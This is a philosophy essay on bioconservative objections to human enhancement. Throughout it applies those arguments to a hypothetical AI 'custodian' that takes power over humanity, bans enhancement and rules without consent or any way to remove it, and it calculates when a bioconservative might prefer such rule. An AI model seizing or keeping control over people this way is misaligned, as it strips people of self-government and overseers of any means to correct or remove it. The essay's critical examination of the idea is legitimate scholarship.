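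Annas and colleagues are more concerned with what posthumans would do than with what they would be entitled to do. They expect the trouble to start with cloning, because scientists who could clone people would then try to alter the clones to make "better" children. If they succeeded, a new species or subspecies would appear, whose members would probably see ordinary humans as "inferior, even savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might anticipate this and kill the posthumans first. Annas and colleagues therefore call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

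They proposed a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, drafted with others around a conference at Boston University in September 2001. Governments that joined would have to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm deliberately given an inheritable genetic change. No country could opt out of particular clauses. The text makes no exception for inherited diseases, but it doesn't cover changes that aren't inherited, so a healthy short boy could still have growth hormone. The convention never came into force. Even a narrower French and German plan for a treaty against human cloning stalled in November 2003, when a United Nations committee suspended work on it by 80 votes to 79, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003).

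Bostrom replies that one group may always decide that another is fit for slavery or slaughter, and that societies have laws and institutions to prevent this. These work even though citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence. For example, the tallest 90% of the population don't band together to kill or enslave the shortest 10%, though they already could. He also doubts that enhancement would produce two separate species, and expects a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with those who have none.

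The example of height is a little too reassuring, because tall people have never thought of themselves as a nation. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists organised the killing of at least half a million Tutsi, with whom they shared a language and mostly a religion. Very small differences can be enough for mass killing once people have learned to see each other as separate groups. But Rwanda is also awkward for Annas and colleagues, who say that membership in the human species is central to human rights, because belonging to the same species as their killers didn't protect the victims.

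The important question, then, seems to be whether enhanced people would form a distinct community with far more power than everyone else. Annas and colleagues think unequal access makes this likely. They call the hope of equal access "pie in the sky" in a world where, they say, fewer than one person in ten can get modern medical care. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, adds that some people might become so different that they could no longer empathise with the unenhanced. But Douglas also expects enhancement to benefit unenhanced people, for example through lower prices and faster scientific progress. People who benefit from others' enhancement have less reason to attack them. Annas and colleagues describe a possible outcome and call it "predictable", but they give little evidence that it would happen.

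### Habermas and the designed child

In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas worries that a person and whoever chose her genes could not relate as equals, even if there were no violence and no difference in ability between them. He argues that people who regard each other as free and equal can in principle change places, as when a pupil later teaches her teacher, but a designed daughter can never design her father. He also thinks she might be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, because she would find someone else's intentions built into her body. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Habermas says that knowing her genes were chosen could undermine "the essentially symmetrical relations between free and equal human beings".

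The usual reply, which Sandel also makes, is that nobody chooses their own genes. Bostrom argues that a girl whose parents picked her genes would have as much choice about her life as one whose genes came from chance, and might have more, since health, intelligence and self-control give people more options than they take away. He also recalls that people in the 1970s predicted that children conceived by in vitro fertilization would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned how they were conceived, and that this prediction proved entirely false.

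This is a good answer to the fear that a designed child would have fewer options, but it doesn't answer what Habermas says about equality. A woman who is tone-deaf by chance has nobody to blame. If she is tone-deaf because her father wanted an athlete who wouldn't waste time on music, she has the same options, but her father decided something about her body to suit himself. The IVF evidence doesn't settle the matter either, because those parents had help conceiving a child and generally didn't choose what she would be like.

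Parents also shape their children through upbringing, so Habermas has to explain why choosing a gene for musical ability is worse than compulsory violin lessons. He answers that a child can contest her upbringing. Her parents raise her largely by talking to her, giving reasons and expecting things of her, and she can talk back. She may give up the violin at fifteen, and at thirty she may decide that her parents were wrong about nearly everything and revise what they taught her. But her parents chose the gene before she existed, and she can't undo that choice by arguing with them later.

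The distinction is real but less sharp than he needs. Much of upbringing happens before a child can object. She doesn't choose her first language, and if she is badly fed as a baby, she can't regain the lost height as an adult. A gene for musical talent, meanwhile, doesn't make anyone play. The designed daughter can give up the violin too, and in doing so she rejects her parents' plan for her, which is surely the main thing she would want to reject. Bostrom adds, in answer to a similar worry of Hans Jonas's, that later generations will probably have better technology than their parents and could reverse changes they disliked.

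Habermas could also face the objection that having a child is already a one-sided decision, since no daughter can give birth to her mother. He replies that this decision determines only that the child exists, not what she will be like. That seems right, and it helps show that his argument is strongest when parents choose a trait that suits one kind of life and gets in the way of others, as the father of the tone-deaf athlete did. The argument is much weaker against a better immune system, which would serve a violinist and an athlete equally well. It gives no reason to stop adults from enhancing themselves, because a woman who takes a memory drug, for example, is designing only herself.

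### Equal to one another, and beneath an AI custodian

Applying these arguments to custody again requires inference. At first sight, custody gives bioconservatives what they wanted. Everyone would still have Factor X, whatever it is. No new species would appear, and no father could design his daughter. The judge would still be cleverer than the burglar, but only by as much as people have always differed.

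Montesquieu remarked in the eighteenth century that people are equal in a republic because they are everything, and equal under a despot because they are nothing. People in the AI's custody would be equal in the second way. The AI would hold the superior position that bioconservatives feared posthumans would hold, and the ban on enhancement would help to keep it there.

Fukuyama's own example is the Declaration of Independence, which says that all men are created equal, and then that governments derive their just powers from the consent of the governed. Jefferson thought the second idea followed closely from the first. If nobody is naturally another's superior, nobody may rule without permission. People kept unmodified in an AI's custody would remain equal to one another, but they would be governed without their consent.

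Bostrom's reply to Annas and colleagues also fails here. Laws can protect weak people from strong ones because no single person is strong enough to defy everyone else. Thomas Hobbes thought this was the most basic kind of human equality, since even the weakest person can kill the strongest by trickery or with help from friends. Neither method would work against an AI custodian. Bostrom himself made an exception for a being capable enough to take over the planet. He mentioned superintelligent machines as a possible example, and said that whoever made one would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations. People under a custodian would therefore depend entirely on its good character, without the courts, elections and strength of numbers that would also protect people living alongside moderately enhanced neighbours.

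Annas and colleagues would also object that an AI custodian represents nobody. They thought that only a body representing everyone on the planet could decide to alter the human species. They hoped this body would refuse, but allowed that cloning might be justified if a catastrophe had left all humans sterile. A custodian that kept people unmodified would take away the body's power to approve any change.

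On Habermas's argument, an AI custodian would keep parents and children on equal terms but put everyone in an unequal relationship with itself. No one could ever change places with it, and it would not have to listen to anyone who argued with it. A fifteen-year-old who rejects her upbringing can look forward to leaving home, but people under the custodian would have no such prospect. Habermas has also argued throughout his political writings that citizens are free under the law only when they can see themselves as its authors. He might well support a law against designing children if citizens had passed it themselves, and still object to the same rule from a custodian. He would have even less reason to accept a ban on adults enhancing themselves, because his argument doesn't support that ban, whoever imposes it.

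On Buchanan's account, an AI custodian that could reason with people and answer for its actions would be a person, and its vast intelligence would give it no higher moral status than other people. If it weren't a person, it would have an even weaker claim to rank above them. Someone might conclude that its power over people would therefore be acceptable, because they would be its equals in moral status, the kind of equality that matters most.

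Slavery suggests that equal moral status makes an AI custodian's one-sided power over people harder to justify. A slave and his owner have the same moral status, and that is much of what makes slavery wrong, even if the owner is gentle. If people ranked below the custodian, as sheep rank below a farmer, there might be little wrong with its managing them kindly.

We accept some unequal power between equals. A surgeon has enormous power over an unconscious patient, but the patient agreed to the operation and will wake up. Adults exclude children from politics, and Douglas suggests in the 2015 paper that beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might have a similar right to exclude us. A custodian could make the same case. But most children will grow up and vote, and even adults whose disabilities leave them permanently under a guardian can have courts supervise the guardian. People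 in custody could not appeal to anyone above the custodian, and the ban would stop them from growing into its equals.

If Agar is right, the custodian might have higher status than any human and could be entitled to sacrifice people for its own benefit. Agar's argument would then be a reason not to build it. Once the custodian existed, though, the argument would count less clearly against enhancement. Agar objects to creating post-persons because people who remained unenhanced would no longer have the highest status, and under this custodian everyone would already have lost it. Enhancing only some people would still put more beings above the rest. Enhancing everyone who wished it might be the only way to make humans safe from being used.

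A person who mainly fears slaughter could still prefer custody to a world of competing posthumans. A reliably kind custodian would keep her alive, and she might reasonably care more about that than about consent. This is the best defence of custody that the equality arguments offer, and it relies on the prediction of Annas and colleagues. But it doesn't justify the ban, because an AI strong enough to stop everyone from enhancing themselves would surely be strong enough to stop enhanced people from enslaving their neighbours. It could let the woman have her memory drug and step in only if she used her better memory to harm someone.

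## Human nature: the argument for conserving what already exists

Someone could be sure that enhanced people would never harm anyone and still not want humanity to change. She might think that human nature sets the standard of a good human life, so people who altered it would lose their guide to living well. Or she might think that humanity is a valuable thing that already exists, and that we should keep it even if something better could replace it. Bioconservatives often treat these two reasons as one, but only the first fails if human nature is a poor guide to living well.

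### Human nature as a standard

Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* gives the best-known definition of human nature, as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of our species because of genes rather than environment. He means "typical" in a statistical sense. Human heights, for example, cluster around an average, and that distribution is typical of our species even though no single height is.

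Fukuyama also applies human nature to politics, arguing that communism failed because it ignored people's natural inclination to favour their families and own property. He may well be right, but a government's need to accommodate these inclinations is no reason to preserve them.

Typical traits can also be bad. Cruelty to outsiders may be as typical of us as love for our children. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) quotes Buchanan's observation that we can judge human nature to be a mixture of good and bad. This suggests that our standard of goodness is at least somewhat independent of human nature. Buchanan sees nothing wrong with changing the bad parts, provided this doesn't endanger the good ones.

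Fukuyama argues in his Foreign Policy essay that the good and bad parts of human nature are closely connected. He says that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either, and that people without aggression couldn't defend themselves. This is plausible for some emotions, and a good reason to be careful with them. It is much less plausible for ageing, since our capacity for love doesn't seem to depend on losing our hearing in old age. Natural selection has little effect on what happens to us after we have had children, so, as Blackford explains, the decline of old age is probably a side effect of evolution and not something it favoured.

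Natural-law philosophers avoid the statistical problem by starting from what fulfils people. In *Biotech Enhancement and Natural Law* (The New Atlantis, 2008), Anderson and Tollefsen describe human beings as rational animals and list the goods we have reason to pursue for their own sake, including life and health, knowledge, beauty, skilled work and play, friendship, marriage and inner harmony. They accept an enhancement in principle if it helps people take part in these goods more fully, doesn't deliberately damage any of them, and leaves people to act for themselves. They would rule out a download that installed a friendship, since friends have to commit themselves to each other. But they are willing to consider larger lungs for swimmers and singers, perfect pitch for musicians, and even a brain implant that connects to the internet.

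Anderson and Tollefsen still oppose many of the likely methods of enhancement, such as experiments on embryos, and they think that a life lengthened by centuries would come to seem a curse. But they also think that people whose bodies were changed would keep the same nature as long as they remained free, rational animals with the same basic goods to pursue. One of the more careful attempts to use human nature as a standard therefore permits a good deal of enhancement.

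### Agar on what people value as humans

Agar, who also warned against creating beings of higher moral status, has a different reason to stay near the human range. As Blackford explains, he holds that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Marathons, for example, matter to people partly because they are so hard for a human body. A runner who could keep up 60 kilometres an hour would finish one in about 42 minutes, and might find it no more interesting than a walk to the shops.

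Agar therefore endorses moderate enhancement, which improves an ability to a level within or close to what is currently possible for humans, and rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond it. He illustrates the limits of the human range with Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and Jeanne Calment's lifespan of 122 years. Giving growth hormone to a healthy short boy would certainly count as moderate enhancement, and so could a genetic change that let an ordinary man run like an elite athlete.

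Blackford doubts that humans share enough values to support this. Nearly all societies value safety and love of kin, but beyond that they differ widely, and so do the people within them. Many people also resent human limits. Agar himself accepts that wanting a longer life or a better mind is a human desire, so someone can judge everything by human values without valuing staying human.

Blackford thinks Agar's case depends more on the problem of transformative change, meaning change that alters the values a person will later use to judge it. A woman whose intellect grew a hundredfold might stop caring about her husband and her work and be perfectly content, but knowing this beforehand would hardly reassure her. Bostrom and Ord (2006) point out in *The Reversal Test* that children's minds also change profoundly, and we don't think growing up is bad for them. But parents can tell a child something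 about being an adult because they already are adults, and nobody could do this for the first radically enhanced person.

Blackford concludes that even people who would welcome radical enhancement have some reason to proceed in small steps. This is sensible advice, but it gives no reason to refuse a small first enhancement.

### Cohen's bias in favour of what exists

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason for conserving humanity that doesn't require human nature to be a good standard. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable.

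Suppose an old college is worth 10, and we could demolish it and build one worth 12. Someone who cares only about total value would demolish it, and would do the same for a replacement worth 10.1. Cohen would keep the old college. If the replacement were worth 100, he might let the old one go, but he would still think the loss was worth regretting.

Cohen didn't say at what value between 12 and 100 replacement becomes justified. Harry Brighouse (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him telling readers not to expect him to say how much weight this conservative truth should have against others. The omission matters because transhumanists value posthumanity at much more than 12. Bostrom imagines posthuman music far better than Mozart's, which seems closer to 100.

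Cohen describes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it, and Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) illustrate both in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*. Cohen calls the first particular value. Suppose that Michelangelo could have made an even more beautiful statue by destroying his *David* and reusing its rare material. Someone who objects to this values this particular statue, and not just its beauty. Cohen calls the second personal value. A family might keep an arthritic old dog when a friend offers them a livelier puppy, because of the years they have spent with the old dog.

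Cohen thought that human beings have value of both kinds. They are valuable creatures, and "they are us". When he considered a genetic change that would eliminate envy, he said he wouldn't want to remove all our bad features, partly because they belong to the package we cherish.

Buchanan's objection therefore doesn't apply to Cohen's argument. Humanity is the product of a blind process and has many flaws, but a flawed thing can still be worth conserving, as an old dog is. Pugh and colleagues note that if we had evolved differently, Cohen would have had the same reason to conserve that other nature. By the same reasoning, posthumans would deserve this protection once they existed, because the bias is towards whoever already exists.

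Some philosophers doubt that we need such a bias. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that someone who wants the most value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. If the old college scores 10 for its buildings and 3 for its history, it is worth more than a new one that scores less than 13, even without a bias towards what already exists.

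In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) describes cases in which the bias seems mistaken. We have no reason to keep a pleasant sensation when we could have a better one. He also imagines that All Souls, an Oxford college and one of Cohen's favourite examples, has just turned itself into a Christian rock label. If the label has some value of its own, Cohen's principle gives us a reason to preserve it but no reason to restore the college.

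Nebel proposes instead that we should preserve something worth caring about for its own sake when, and because, doing so is good for the thing itself. His principle explains why it would be wrong to kill a woman and replace her with someone happier. It seems to give no reason to refuse her a memory drug, since she would still exist after taking it and might be better off.

### Why Cohen's view leaves room for enhancement

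Pugh and colleagues think Cohen's view supports a better objection to enhancement than the familiar ones, though a limited one. Cohen held that justice always outweighs the conservative bias. He also wanted to stop brute luck from affecting how much people get, and hardly anything depends more on brute luck than our genes. So a society that followed his politics might have to enhance the people with the least natural talent.

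Some enhancements would also conserve valuable things that already exist. A drug that slowed ageing would preserve people's hearing, memory and strength, much as masons preserve a college by replacing its worn stone. A conservative could answer that the present human lifespan exists too, and so deserves to be kept. Pugh and colleagues reply that the shorter lifespan of the past also existed, and its loss seems to have been no reason at all against the measures that lengthened it.

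Things can also change a lot without losing their identity. All Souls has acquired plumbing and electricity and is still All Souls, whereas a modern glass tower in the main quad, even a beautiful one, would spoil it. Pugh and colleagues call changes like the plumbing "organic". They admit the idea is vague, but roughly, a change is organic if the thing keeps enough of its form and function for us to feel that its history continues. Few conservatives regret that average IQ scores have risen over several generations. But if all new babies were girls, a possibility Pugh and colleagues take from Sparrow, the change would be much more like the glass tower.

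Pugh and colleagues also distinguish improving something from replacing it. A man who leaves his wife for someone more charming has replaced her, but a woman who is glad when her husband decides to take a drug for his pathological envy may be trying to save her marriage to him. They suggest that our readiness to improve ourselves is part of what makes human nature valuable, in which case a conservative should want to conserve that readiness too.

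The argument also faces a difficulty because bioconservatives worry mostly about future generations, who don't exist yet. Pugh and colleagues think the appeal to particular value would therefore cover only changes we make to ourselves, unless humanity itself counts as an existing thing. It probably can, just as All Souls can. Cohen wanted to conserve the college as well as the people in it, and it will still exist after all its present fellows have died.

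### Partiality for humanity

In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu tried to strengthen the argument. Most people think you may save your mother from a fire before saving a stranger. If we may favour our families, perhaps we may also favour humanity, and prefer its survival to the arrival of superior posthumans.

An obvious worry is that favouring humans because they are human resembles racism. Bernard Williams thought someone's being human is a basic reason to help them and needs no further support. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking what is so good about humans. Pugh and colleagues object that a racist could claim race is a basic reason too. They also think we would feel much less urgency if everyone in the building were permanently unconscious, which suggests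 that we care more about persons than about the species.

They prefer to build on Thomas Hurka's account of loyalty to a nation, in which loyalty depends on a shared history and on the good that people have produced together. Former SS soldiers share a history, but because it is an evil one, it doesn't justify them in favouring each other. Humans have together produced science, art and a great deal of welfare, as well as much evil, and no other species shared in the history that gave us the abilities to do so.

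Partiality for humanity allows bioconservatives to admit that posthumans might be cleverer, happier and kinder, and still prefer humanity, just as a father can prefer his own daughter while admitting that the neighbours' daughter is cleverer. But Pugh and colleagues think this partiality is weaker than the reasons we have to protect persons of any kind. If moral enhancement were the only way to stop terrorists from killing everyone with an engineered virus, partiality would be no reason to refuse it. Nor would partiality count against slower ageing, which would let people take part in human projects for longer. It mainly counts against sudden, radical change. Pugh and colleagues argue that even a complete change in human nature need not break our shared history if it happens gradually enough.

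This last claim seems too favourable to gradual change. In their earlier paper, they pointed out that the glass tower would spoil All Souls even if the builders put it up very slowly. Suppose each generation differed only slightly from its parents, but the last had no interest in music, friendship or children. No generation would have differed sharply from the one before, yet someone partial to humanity would surely feel that she had lost it. Bioconservatives therefore have reason to care about the direction of change as well as its speed, though this gives them no reason to refuse every enhancement.

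### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suspect that much of the opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of customers with reliable service preferred what they had, and fewer than 6% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with unreliable service, 58% preferred what they had, and again fewer than 6% preferred the other group's service. It is hard to believe that nearly everyone had happened to get the service that suited them.

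Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is meant to detect this bias in judgements about a single trait, such as intelligence. Suppose a safe, affordable treatment would make everyone slightly more intelligent, and a critic expects bad results, perhaps because people would get bored more easily or invent more destructive weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask her whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. She will almost certainly say no.

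The critic now has to believe that things go better at our present average intelligence than they would if it were slightly higher or slightly lower, which would put us at a local peak. Few of the many possible levels can be peaks, so it would be quite a coincidence if we were already at one, and she needs to explain why we are.

There is sometimes a good reason why evolution hasn't already given us a trait that would benefit us. Evolution has probably matched the size of our hearts to the size of our bodies, but it is less likely to have given us the best level of intelligence for modern life. Our ancestors didn't have to read, they often lacked the food to fuel a larger brain, and their babies' heads had to fit through the birth canal. Natural selection also favours traits that lead to more descendants, whether or not those traits help people live well.

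The effort and expense of changing can also be a good reason to keep things as they are. If everyone became four inches taller, nobody would gain much, and we would have to alter our clothes, vehicles and buildings. We might sensibly stay at our present height without thinking it ideal. But Bostrom and Ord argue that if we raised intelligence, we would have to make adjustments such as new school curricula only once, while the benefits would be permanent.

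Bostrom and Ord complain that the President's Council on Bioethics nearly applied the reversal test to ageing and then dropped the subject. In *Beyond Therapy*, the council wondered whether people had already extended their lives too far, if too long a life loses some of its worth. It said it wouldn't want to shorten lives again, but it didn't consider the present average lifespan ideal either. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks longer and shorter lives would both be worse, it should explain why. They think Sandel may pass the test, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children than they have now.

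Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to account for the costs and risks of change. In their example, a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage that would lower the average IQ from 100 to 95. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently adds five points, so people use it and the average stays at 100. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and the average will rise to 105 unless someone intervenes. It would be absurd to poison the water again to keep the average at 100. Bostrom and Ord conclude that we have a strong reason to think using the therapy would be good even if the chemical had never entered the water.

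A critic could reply that poisoning people injures them, whereas declining to enhance them does not. Bostrom and Ord allow for such moral differences, but they are arguing about consequences, and the consequences of ending at 105 look much the same in both cases. They also concede that the simple reversal test is less decisive about very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Agar could pass the test by saying that the best level of intelligence is somewhat higher than ours but far lower than a posthuman's.

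Cohen has a more basic reply, which is that he never said humanity is at a peak and so doesn't have to explain why it would be. The family with the old dog would refuse to exchange her for any other dog, better or worse, and they needn't think she is the best dog possible. Nebel argues along these lines in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational when it protects existing things of value.

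This reply works well as a defence of humanity as a whole, but less well for any single trait. People love dogs, colleges and each other, but not an average IQ of 100. A conservative who objected to raising that average by five points would have to show that the increase would damage something people do cherish. The rise in IQ scores over recent generations doesn't seem to have done so.

### What a custodian would conserve

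Applying these views to an AI custodian again takes inference, but Cohen's argument fits one better than any other bioconservative argument does. Sandel wants people to be humble and Kass wants them to act nobly, and nobody can do either for them. Cohen wants existing valuable things to be conserved, which a guardian can do whether or not it values them. If what matters most is that humanity survives as the kind of thing it is, a custodian that barred enhancement would protect it more securely than any treaty could.

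Cohen's view also suggests how people could miss out on posthumanity without suffering the disaster that Bostrom called a crunch. They would have kept something worth 10 and given up something worth 12, though this is less comforting if posthumanity would have been worth 100.

The poisoned water makes it unclear what the custodian would be conserving. The custodian treats disease, so it would presumably supply the gene therapy. When the chemical disappeared, average IQ would rise to 105 without anyone having decided to exceed 100. A custodian that only forbade people to enhance themselves could leave them there. Nobody who cherished humanity would insist on keeping human abilities exactly as they are, because a custodian with that aim would have to make everyone duller again. It would also have had reason to interfere with whatever raised IQ scores in the twentieth century, such as better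 schooling and food.

The argument that best supports conserving humanity is also an argument against custody, because self-government is another valuable thing that already exists. Many people live under governments they can vote out, and value this highly. The custodian might rule more wisely than they do, but Cohen's bias is against giving up a valuable thing just because something a little better could replace it. If self-government is worth 10 and the custodian's rule would be worth 12, a conservative should keep self-government.

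The ban alone wouldn't have to end self-government. Germany's constitution contains some principles that no amendment can change, including respect for human dignity, and Germany is still a democracy. But Germans drafted that constitution, and it allows the German people to freely adopt a new one. Under custody, parliaments might still pass laws about roads and schools, but only with the permission of a custodian that voters could never remove.

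Custody would also remove much of the reason for open-ended inquiry. Scientists who study how memory fails in dementia may well discover how to improve a healthy memory. The custodian could stop their research and look for a cure itself, or it could let them continue but forbid anyone to use their findings to improve healthy memories. People could still argue, as they have since Plato, about what sort of people there should be, but their conclusions could not change whether anyone was enhanced.

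Anderson and Tollefsen would have a related complaint. They think the ability to shape ourselves by our choices is part of human nature, and they say we don't want lives of "merely passive benefit". People in custody could still shape themselves through study, work and marriage, but a custodian could greatly reduce their opportunities to do so without changing any human genes.

In 1987, American biologists caught the last wild California condor, which put all 27 surviving birds in captivity. This probably saved the species, but the biologists wanted condors to live in the wild again, so they bred them in zoos and began releasing them in 1992. An AI custodian, by contrast, would keep humanity safe with no intention of ever releasing it.

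Cohen's bias might eventually favour custody. After three hundred years, people would have festivals, friendships and local councils that had grown up under the custodian, and nobody alive would have voted in a free country. As Nebel showed with the rock label, Cohen's principle gives us reason to preserve what exists now, but not to restore what we have lost. But Cohen also thought that justice always outweighs this bias. If it is unjust to rule people without their consent, they would be right to want the custodian gone even if they loved the festivals.

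## Whether being kept unenhanced is a harm: the comparison worked through

People who loved their festivals and had never known another way of life might not feel harmed by the custodian. But someone can be harmed without noticing, as when a clerk steals from a bank account that its owner never checks. The owner has less money than she would have had. The comparative account of harm generalises from this, holding that an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, says more exactly that an event harms a person overall if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the closest is the one that differs least from what actually happened.

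Suppose a healthy woman of fifty in the AI's custody wants a drug that would slow her ageing and let her live to 150. Chemists know how to make it, but the AI won't let them. A transhumanist would say that the ban harms her, because she loses decades of good life. Kass would say that it doesn't, because he thinks a life with a built-in limit is better for the person who lives it. They could accept the same account of harm and still reach different conclusions, because they disagree about which life would be better for her. Some bioconservatives might admit that the extra decades would be good for her but oppose the drug because of what it would do to society. They would have to accept that the ban harms her and argue that the harm is worth it.

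### Worse off than in which alternative?

The answer also depends on what we imagine taking away. If we take away only the ban, the woman still has a custodian that cures her diseases, and she also gets the drug. If we take away the custodian, she might live in a country that sells the drug, or in one where voters have outlawed it, or she might already have died in a war.

A custodian could exploit this. Suppose it would have killed people if it hadn't taken them into custody. Nobody is then worse off than they would otherwise have been, so on the comparative account custody has harmed nobody. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes a case with the same structure. The Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't, he would have sprayed both, though he could have left Batman alone. The comparative account implies that the Joker did Batman no harm, which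 is very hard to believe. Likewise, a custodian shouldn't be able to call its rule harmless just because it would otherwise have done something worse.

We could instead compare people with how they were before. *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* defends a view partly of this kind, on which someone suffers harm if her well-being is negative or she is worse off than she was. Nobody had the ageing drug before the custodian took over, so on this view merely going without it wouldn't harm anyone who lived comfortably. But Johansson and Risberg also imagine a boy who is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He is no worse off than before, yet she has plainly harmed him. A bioconservative could answer that the boy was returning to health, while the woman wants to go beyond it. That difference may matter morally, but it doesn't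 show that she loses less than he does.

Withholding a benefit isn't always a harm, though. In another of their cases, Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs but would otherwise have given him an even better set. The comparative account implies that the gift harmed Robin, which seems wrong. If the custodian had invented the ageing drug and kept it to itself, we might likewise say only that it was less generous than it could have been. But it also stops people from making the drug themselves, which is more like confiscating clubs Robin had paid for, and most of us would call that a harm.

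Another possible baseline is what would have happened if the custodian had done nothing. Daniel Immerman has proposed an account of harm along these lines. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, object that it fails when an agent does several things at once. A custodian that cures the woman's diseases, keeps the peace and forbids the drug may leave her far better off overall than if it had done nothing. The ban could still harm her, just as a surgeon who saves a patient's life and steals his watch harms him by stealing the watch.

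Johansson and Risberg's own view is that to harm someone is simply to affect her well-being adversely, and they don't analyse this further. This view works well for the cases of Batman and the sick boy. It helps less with custody, where people disagree about whether the effect is adverse.

There may also be no fact about what would have happened otherwise. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises an argument by Adam Wingårdh that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without it. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that the comparative account faces a similar problem if physics is chancy. On the standard way of assessing what would have happened, the value of any event for a person could lie anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial.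 Any such problem is much bigger for a century of world history than for a stolen watch. But someone deciding whether to build a custodian can ask how likely each alternative is, and how good it would be, without knowing which would happen.

### People who would not otherwise exist

The woman of fifty might have been alive before the custodian took over. If custody lasted, most people in it would be born after it began, and the comparison works differently for them.

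The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells a case of Derek Parfit's. Betty can conceive a child now, who will have a hard life that is still worth living, or wait and have a different child with a better life. It seems she should wait. But if she doesn't, her child can't say he would have been better off had she waited, because then he would never have existed. This is the non-identity problem, which Roberts (2009) describes in *The nonidentity problem* as an apparent paradox. In some such cases the choice clearly seems wrong, yet it is unclear why it would be if the child's life is worth having and nobody else's interests are at stake.

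A custodian's takeover would change where people worked, whom they met and when they conceived, so after a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed without it. A man born two hundred years into custody therefore couldn't say that the takeover had left him worse off. If his life was worth living, the comparative account implies that the takeover didn't harm him, however much better other people's lives would have been in a free world.

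He could still complain about the ban. He already exists when the custodian denies him the ageing drug at fifty, and if a longer life would be good for him, he would be better off with the drug. So the custodian can use the non-identity problem to defend taking power, but not to defend enforcing the ban on people who are already alive.

Whether forbidding a genetic change before birth harms anyone depends partly on whether it changes who is born. If a doctor could alter a gene in an embryo she was going to implant anyway, the same person would presumably be born, and forbidding the change might harm that person. If the parents wanted to select a different embryo, forbidding it would mean that a different child was born, and that child would owe her existence to the ban. The same reasoning is awkward for bioconservatives, because if Habermas's designed daughter came from an embryo her parents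 selected, she can't say that their choice made her worse off, since she wouldn't have been born without it.

To judge a whole future of custody, then, we have to compare it with other futures as well as ask how each person in it has fared. We would be measuring a loss to humanity as a whole. "Loss" is a better word than "harm" here, since humanity doesn't obviously have a well-being of its own. A "crunch", in Bostrom's sense, is a loss of this sort.

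### When a bioconservative should prefer custody

Suppose a bioconservative values free restraint, in which people could enhance themselves but choose not to, at 100. She gives custody 60, because people stay unmodified but no longer govern themselves, and because enforcing the ban may itself cause harm. She gives free enhancement 40 and extinction 0. These numbers are illustrative, and another bioconservative might choose very different ones.

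If she had to choose between custody and enhancement, she would choose custody. But without a custodian, people might restrain themselves. Let p be the probability that they would enhance themselves instead, and leave extinction aside for now. A future without a custodian is then worth, on average:

40p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 60p

Custody is better only when 60 is greater than 100 − 60p, so p must be greater than two thirds. If she thinks people are as likely as not to enhance themselves, the free future is worth 70 and she should reject custody. If she thinks the chance is 90%, the free future is worth 46 and she should accept custody. Even then, custody is worth 40 less to her than free restraint.

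A bioconservative might therefore have reason to want a custodian, but only if she expects to fail to persuade people. Failure looks likely over a long enough period. If each generation had only a 1% chance of giving up restraint, the chance that at least one would do so within 110 generations, or about 3,000 years, would be about two thirds. She might reasonably reply that 3,000 years of freely chosen restraint would be worth a good deal in themselves.

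The result also depends heavily on the value of custody. If she gave it 80, she should prefer it whenever p was above one third. At 50, p would have to be above five sixths, and at 40 or less, custody could never beat the free future. Someone who, like Cohen, mainly wants humanity to survive as it is might choose a number near 80. Someone who mainly wants people to be humble or noble might go below 40, since the ban can't make them so. Two bioconservatives who agree on how likely enhancement is could therefore still disagree about custody.

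### Doubts about which values are right

The bioconservative might also wonder whether she is wrong about enhancement. Suppose a transhumanist agrees with her about everything else but thinks free enhancement is worth 1,000.

| Future | Bioconservative scale | Transhumanist scale |
|---|---|---|
| Free restraint | 100 | 100 |
| Custody | 60 | 60 |
| Free enhancement | 40 | 1,000 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |

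Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles. One well-known rule for dealing with it is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it. For each option, we multiply its choiceworthiness under each moral view by our credence in that view (how strongly we believe it) and add up the results.

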